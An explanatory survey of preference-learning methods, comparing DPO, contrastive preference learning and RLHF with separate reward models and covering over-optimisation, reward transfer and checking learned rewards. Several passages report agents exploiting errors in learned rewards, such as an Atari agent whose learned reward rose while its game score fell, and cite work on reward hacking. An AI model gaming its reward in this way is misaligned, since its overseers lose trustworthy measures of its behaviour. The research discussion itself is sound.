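Suppose people compare two clips of a robot gripper. In one, the gripper starts far from a drawer and moves towards the handle. In the other, it starts on the handle and lets go. Most people would prefer the first clip. But if only an open drawer earns reward, both clips total 0, and the usual model, which assumes people compare total reward, predicts that they will choose at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. On a collected set of human judgements,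 the regret model described people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards fitted with it led to better policies.

The regret of a step depends on the advantage of the action taken, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much worse it is than acting optimally. In the maximum-entropy setting, the policy is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, so this difference is exactly $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) makes the substitution and predicts that a person prefers clip $\xi^+$ to clip $\xi^-$ with probability

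$$P(\xi^+ \succ \xi^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\Big).$$

Training uses only supervised learning to make the observed preferences as likely as possible, with no reward model, value function or trial and error. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method because total reward may not model human judgement well and because the reinforcement learning that a reward model would require is difficult.

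### Where the savings come from

In the earlier memory calculation, the four models used in RLHF with PPO took 252 gigabytes. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, which take 126 gigabytes. Since the answers don't change during training, a developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory, which leaves 112 gigabytes.

Most of this saving comes from dropping the value model, which takes 112 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the reward model. Fitting a reward model to comparisons also takes very little computation, so a method that removed only that stage would save almost none. DPO saves more because the policy no longer has to generate new answers, which is the slowest part of RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with simpler code and more stable training. However, people still have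 to judge just as many pairs.

RCE and SQIL save less computation, because the robot still has to practise and an algorithm still has to estimate values from its experience. They mainly remove a classifier, its settings and the need to balance it with the policy. SQIL and IQ-Learn save much more compared with IRL that trains a policy to completion for every candidate reward, because they train only once.

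### The reward that remains

Each of these methods still contains a reward or something close to it, as the table shows.

| Method | Data | Practice during training | What the trained network implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | Success examples | Yes, in the experiments | A reward equal to the odds now minus $\gamma$ times the odds at the next step |
| SQIL | Demonstrations | Yes | A reward of $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ |
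| IQ-Learn | Demonstrations | Optional | A reward of $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ |
| DPO | Comparisons of answers | No | A reward of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt |
| Contrastive preference learning | Comparisons of clips | No | An advantage of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |

Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't correct errors that come from the data. In the earlier case where 70% of judges prefer a confident wrong answer, suppose the reference policy gives the right and wrong answers equally often. DPO fits the 70% with an implicit reward gap of 0.85, just as a reward model would. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the wrong answer about 4,800 times as often as the right one. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and a perfect optimiser would produce the same ratio. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that, under mild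 assumptions, DPO's formula can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish, including wrong ones.

When RCE collects data during training, it gives lower odds to success states that it visits frequently, as VICE does. In a small navigation task with two groups of success examples, RCE trained on a fixed set of evenly spread data went straight to the nearer group. When RCE kept adding its own experience, it learned to visit both.

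Direct methods also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. Suppose the only data on a prompt are two contradictory judgements, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other the reverse, and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often. It could give each of them half the time, or give each of them 0.5% of the time and an answer nobody has judged the other 99%. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* to show that the comparisons leave DPO's policy underdetermined.

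Probability can drift in this way even without contradictory labels. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The implicit reward gap rises from 0 to 1.6 for $\beta = 1$, so the loss falls. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, whose quality the comparisons don't measure. In a toy task with a single comparison, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO and two related methods lowered the probability of both compared sequences, while sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share. A reward model would also be unreliable on unjudged answers, but in RLHF the policy generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them and a developer can have them checked.

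### Over-optimisation without a reward model

To measure the effect in language models, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed gap, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

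Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, as in Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, $d(a' - b'\log d)$, also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. With weak penalties, the policies performed best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse through over-optimisation.

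The smallest models over-optimised almost immediately. IPO resisted over-optimisation best, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on length to predict what people prefer. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

These declines are hard to detect from the training figures. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons usefully predicted the win rate. A developer who uses DPO therefore needs regular outside judgements of the policy's answers, just as one who trains against a frozen reward does. In RLHF the policy already generates answers during training, but with DPO the developer has to generate them separately.

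### Training a prediction through its decisions

An intermediate option keeps the separate model but trains it to improve the resulting policy. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where part of the task is unknown, such as the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states. A network with weights $w$ predicts the missing numbers $\theta$ from known features, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy $\pi^*$ for the predicted task. In wildlife conservation, for example, a network could predict the risk of poaching from the terrain, and the policy would direct the rangers' patrols.

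The usual two-stage approach trains the network to make accurate predictions, but accuracy and good decisions can come apart. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. One network predicts 0.90 and 0.95, with a total squared error of 0.0125, and its policy picks the worse action. Another predicts 2.0 and 0.5, with an error of 1.16, and its policy picks the better one. Decision-focused learning favours the second network, because it adjusts $w$ to improve the policy's measured performance. The chain rule splits the gradient into three parts:

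$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}(\pi^*)}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{Eval}(\pi^*)}{d\pi^*}\cdot\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dw}.$$

The middle part, the change in the best policy when the predictions change, is the hard one. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return in the predicted task. At the best policy its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero, and it must stay zero as $\theta$ changes, which gives

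$$\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi^*)\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J_\theta(\pi^*).$$

The first matrix has a row and a column for every parameter of the policy, so it would have $10^{12}$ entries for a policy with a million parameters. Wang, Perrault and colleagues estimate the derivatives from sampled trajectories and compress the matrix. The hypergradient method for IRL involves a similar matrix.

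Decision-focused learning led to better policies on new tasks than the two-stage approach in all three tests: a grid world, finding poachers' snares and treating tuberculosis. Only the grid world involved learning a reward. In the other two, the unknown part was how the situation changes from step to step.

As it stands, the approach can't replace a reward model in RLHF, because it needs the true reward to measure a policy's performance. Wang, Perrault and colleagues had recorded trajectories that included the rewards received. They scored each policy by giving more weight to the trajectories it was likely to produce, and subtracted a penalty when a few trajectories had most of the weight. A developer who has only photographs of open drawers or pairs of judged answers has no recorded rewards to use. With a small set of trustworthy scores, such as those from an audit, the developer could in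 principle train the reward model based on how good the resulting decisions are, but each update would require solving a policy optimisation problem, as in the inner loop of IRL.

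## What a separate reward model gains

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of the most capable language models almost always used two-stage training, and that it also did better than direct methods such as DPO in academic, industry and open-source evaluations. This is surprising, because training the policy directly on the preference comparisons should work at least as well. A separate reward model learns only from those comparisons, so it can't add information about people's preferences, and it usually loses some. The answers that the policy generates during training add no information either, because the reward model scores them and no person does.

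### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that in an idealised case the detour makes no difference. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward, the log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ that it gives to a complete answer. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the permitted policies define, and no others. The reward that best fits the comparisons is then $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$ for some permitted policy $\hat\pi$. Direct training finds the same $\hat\pi$, because it minimises the same loss over the same functions. In the second stage, a new policy maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$, and for each prompt

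$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The right-hand side is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi = \hat\pi$. Perfect reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that direct training had already found.

A second theorem extends this to DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty, assuming also that the permitted policies include the best one overall. Both results hold for any number of comparisons and any coverage, but they assume that the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and that both methods find the exact optimum.

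### An experiment with the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues then trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts by each route. Both routes started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons, DPO loss and settings. On the direct route, the researchers trained the policy on the human comparisons. On the other, they first fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same network with one extra output layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and they trained it on pairs made up of the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. This procedure, called online DPO, is not the usual form of RLHF, but it avoids the confusion of comparing DPO with a different algorithm such as PPO.

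With GPT-4o as the judge, training through the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct training, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller shares of the data. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained directly on the same comparisons, and improved it more than a second pass over those comparisons did. The reward model had apparently picked up something from the data that direct training had not.

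The table gives five explanations that Swamy and colleagues consider incomplete. They don't claim to have excluded any of these factors.

| Possible explanation | Why it seems incomplete |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are better training material | The labels on those answers come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, so they add no human judgements |
| DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy | Both routes used the same penalty, and in other work an explicit KL penalty did not close the whole gap |
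| Extra pairs make the optimisation easier, even if they add no information | Nearly tripling the number of pairs barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one policy's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for |

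The last row is based on a comparison of three ways to compute a reward from the same network. An added output layer ranked held-out pairs most accurately, the policy's log-probabilities came second, and DPO's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy came last. The three methods also ranked in this order in best-of-$n$ selection as $n$ grew.

### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that a model that judges answers can be simpler to learn than one that produces them. Suppose an answer has two words and earns a reward of 1 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to check the second word, but the policy must also choose the first, based on what is likely to follow. If the reference policy gets the second word right 90% of the time after word A and 10% after word B, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy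 raises the probability of A relative to B by a factor of about 2.2, although neither word earns a reward itself. DPO's log-probabilities have to capture this look-ahead, so they resemble a value function more than a reward.

On this view, the first stage finds a simple reward using relatively few comparisons. The second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, while direct training searches among all policies. Ng and Russell's case for inverse reinforcement learning over copying actions similarly relied on rewards being simpler than policies. But they had in mind a small set of candidate rewards, whereas the reward model used to train a language model is often as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues must therefore assume that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, which many experiments suggest but no general theorem guarantees.

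Their evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well at best-of-$n$ selection as ones of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. Small reward models may not be enough for harder tasks. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers barely became a better judge, and using it as the reward did not improve the policy. The main experiments needed a judge with 32 billion parameters. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives more favourable evidence from tasks without checkable answers, where best-of-$n$ selection had a win rate above 50% from $n = 2$ onwards and helped an 8-billion-parameter model more than a 4-billion-parameter one.

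If the explanation is right, the advantage of a reward model should disappear when judging an output is no easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online DPO then improved the directly trained policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They had to use GPT-4o's judgements instead of people's, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the advantage had remained when GPT-4o labelled full-length summaries.

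The second test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The reward model again brought no improvement. This result is weaker evidence, because the reward model could not see the reference summary and may have been a poor judge. Both tests also used one kind of task, and neither tested the prediction that the advantage grows on longer tasks.

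### A different account of the same gap

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that, for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, a separate reward model usually ranks answers more accurately than the reward implicit in a policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues agree that separate reward models are usually more accurate, but they reject the idea that the implicit reward does worse because the network must learn to produce good answers as well as judge them.

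An implicit reward can provably score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the policy's probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta = 2$, that factor is about 7.4. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer could therefore have an implicit reward that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never produce a correct answer.

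They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

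Razin and colleagues attribute the usual gap to the implicit reward's greater dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to prefer one phrase may not raise the score of a paraphrase and can even lower it. In a test where the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, both kinds of reward were 100% accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still 100% accurate, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

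In more realistic tests on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models usually did better than implicit rewards when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. This pattern is hard to explain if judging is always the easier skill to learn.

The two accounts are not complete opposites. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that a network can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them, but it doesn't show that a policy needs more comparisons than a reward model to learn human preferences. The wording account doesn't obviously explain why the advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, since unfamiliar words can mislead an implicit reward even in very short answers. Which account is right matters in practice, because a direct method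 less sensitive to wording might achieve much of what a separate reward model does.

### Which model is too weak

The equivalence theorem can also fail when one of the networks can't represent what it has to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so only the limits of the networks matter.

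| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both routes find the best policy | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Policy network can't represent it** | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both networks can represent the same rewards |

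*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of the bottom-left case. Answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts by giving each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It therefore can't make answer 2 more likely without making answer 1 less likely.

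Suppose there are unlimited comparisons, but nearly all of them pit answer 1 against answer 3. DPO makes answer 1 more likely than answer 3, as the data require, which forces down the probability of answer 2, the best of the three. A reward model with a separate score for each answer learns all the rewards correctly, since even a tiny share of unlimited data is enough. Reinforcement learning can then find the best available $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for a strong KL penalty, but the same thing happens with $\beta = 1$:

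| | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

A real language model is far less constrained than this policy, so the example proves only that the failure can happen with perfectly clean data.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, using a published harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. Online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Online DPO also did better when both networks were weak, which they attribute to an especially poor reward model. InstructGPT used a reward model much smaller than its policy, so a developer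 can't assume the reward model is the stronger of the two.

### Saving comparisons when few features matter

When comparisons are limited, learning a separate reward model can have an advantage over DPO, even if the reward model and the policy can each represent what they need. Shi and colleagues prove this for answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the best policy's choice of first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, which can involve all $d$ features. From $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach a squared error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$.

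With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 92, so RLHF would need roughly a hundredth as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. But the saving depends heavily on $k$. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in an effective reward model. At 5%, $k \log d$ is about 4,600, so RLHF would need about half as many comparisons.

The fast rate also requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which is generally too slow to compute when there are thousands. A practical alternative has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, where the practical method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The proof therefore shows an advantage only for the slow estimator. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models did rank answers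 better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

Neither route does consistently better in other recent experiments. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF while both policies were close to the reference policy. With more training, DPO's win rate fell even as its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving, whereas RLHF's win rate kept rising over the range tested. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with a direct-reward objective on two families of models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Measured against the original Qwen model, DPO won 82% of comparisons and the direct-reward objective won 74%. For Gemma, DPO won 54% and the direct-reward objective won 76%.

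Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference policy isn't too strongly biased towards the worse answers. If it is, a policy can lower DPO's loss and still prefer a worse answer. But they acknowledge that in that case the KL penalty would make the best policy under RLHF prefer the worse answer too.

### Optimising the same reward again

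According to Ng and Russell, reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward, rather than the policy, is the most transferable definition of a task. If someone replaced the drawer robot's two-fingered gripper with a three-fingered one, the old motor commands would no longer work, but a reward for an open drawer would still be correct. General robot reward models such as Robometer depend on this kind of reuse.

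Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, tested whether learned rewards could be reused with simulated robot arms. They learned each reward on one set of objects, froze it, and used it to train new policies on different objects. Rewards learned from picking up and placing 74 household objects transferred to 1,600 others. Rewards for turning taps transferred from 10 taps to 50 others, and rewards for opening cabinet doors transferred from 4 doors to 6 others.

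Since adversarial imitation leaves no lasting reward to reuse, Mu and colleagues train classifiers to separate successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the policy becomes. They divide each task into stages, such as grasping the handle and pulling the door open. If the robot is in stage $k$ and $D_k$ is that stage's classifier, the reward for reaching state $s'$ is

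$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big).$$

The classifier can add or subtract at most a third, so the reward for any state in stage 2 is higher than for any state in stage 1. Within a stage, the reward is higher for states that resemble those in attempts that got further.

On moving objects and turning taps, new policies trained on these rewards did about as well as policies trained on handwritten rewards. On doors, they did worse than policies trained on the handwritten reward, which has over 100 lines of code, but better than policies trained on the other learned rewards. A version of VICE with unlimited success labels never succeeded, even on the original objects, and neither did a reward learned only from recordings.

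The learned part of the reward transfers to a new object only if the simulator also reports which stage the robot has reached. When Mu and colleagues reduced the pick-and-place task to a single stage, the reward failed to train new policies. The experiments changed the objects but not the gripper, so they don't test the strongest argument for reusing a reward. Policies can also be useful on new objects. The policy left over from learning the reward improved quickly with further training, and it did best when that training used the learned reward.

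### When a reward works only once

A learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to artificial comparisons while a simulated robot learned to run, then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. When they gave the original policy 8 million practice steps instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse.

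McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better policy supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of a policy early in training. In a small environment with two rooms, the original policy mostly stayed in one room, and a single learned reward sometimes gave high scores to states in the other. Some new policies trained on that reward earned almost no true reward. New policies trained on the average of five reward models all did at least as well as the original policy.

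The same can happen in more complex tasks. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment that froze the best fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply. Training length also matters. The repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* mostly worked for new policies, but in a blood-glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

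A learned reward can also be specific to the environment it was learned in. Suppose a chair blocks the right side of the cabinet and every demonstrator approaches from the left. The demonstrations fit both a reward for opening the drawer and one that also penalises every command to move right. If someone moves the chair to the left side, a robot retrained on the first reward will learn to go round on the right, while the second reward still discourages this. AIRL addresses the problem by making the reward depend only on the state, so that it can't penalise a command directly, and its experiments tested such rewards in changed environments. A state-only reward could still penalise standing on the right, so the demonstrations need some variety.

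### Knowing what the agent is optimising

Leike and colleagues argue that a separate reward model also helps with alignment, because it keeps the agent's objective distinct from its behaviour. Someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is trying to achieve and can check that objective before a capable agent pursues it. The developer can also replace the agent with a better one without collecting feedback again, though the Atari result shows that the new agent may exploit errors in the reward model that the old one never found.

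The separation also helps a developer locate a fault. If the drawer robot holds the handle without pulling, the developer can score videos of that behaviour and of the drawer opening. If holding the handle scores higher, the reward is wrong, but if opening the drawer does, the reward ranks these two videos correctly and policy training has failed to find the better behaviour. DPO's implicit reward can't provide this check, because the policy is by definition optimal for it.

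Leike and colleagues also want to extend learned rewards to work that people can't judge unaided. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and other agents help the user evaluate it by summarising the plot or checking the grammar. The developer trains these assistants first, on easier tasks that people can judge. The proposal depends on evaluation being easier than production, which Leike and colleagues concede isn't always true. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, is as hard as answering it, unless the answer comes with an explanation to check. They also leave open whether errors would build up from one level of assistants to the next.

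The practical benefit of a separate reward model depends on whether people can understand it. The model is usually a large neural network, no easier to interpret than a policy of the same size. It is often easier to test, though, because a developer can score recordings of dangerous behaviour without having a robot carry it out. The check on wrong-drawer failures worked this way and gave a warning before training.

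Looking inside the reward network can also help. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a network's output, to study a reward fitted to a simple game. The maps suggested that the network followed a different rule from the true reward, although the two gave nearly the same scores in that game. In a modified version of the game, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed its goal. But the paper found that such tools can't directly predict how an error in the reward will affect the policy.

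Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because training may not find the best policy. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent receives and the one its behaviour appears to optimise. A developer who has checked the reward therefore still has to test the policy, as they would with a direct method.
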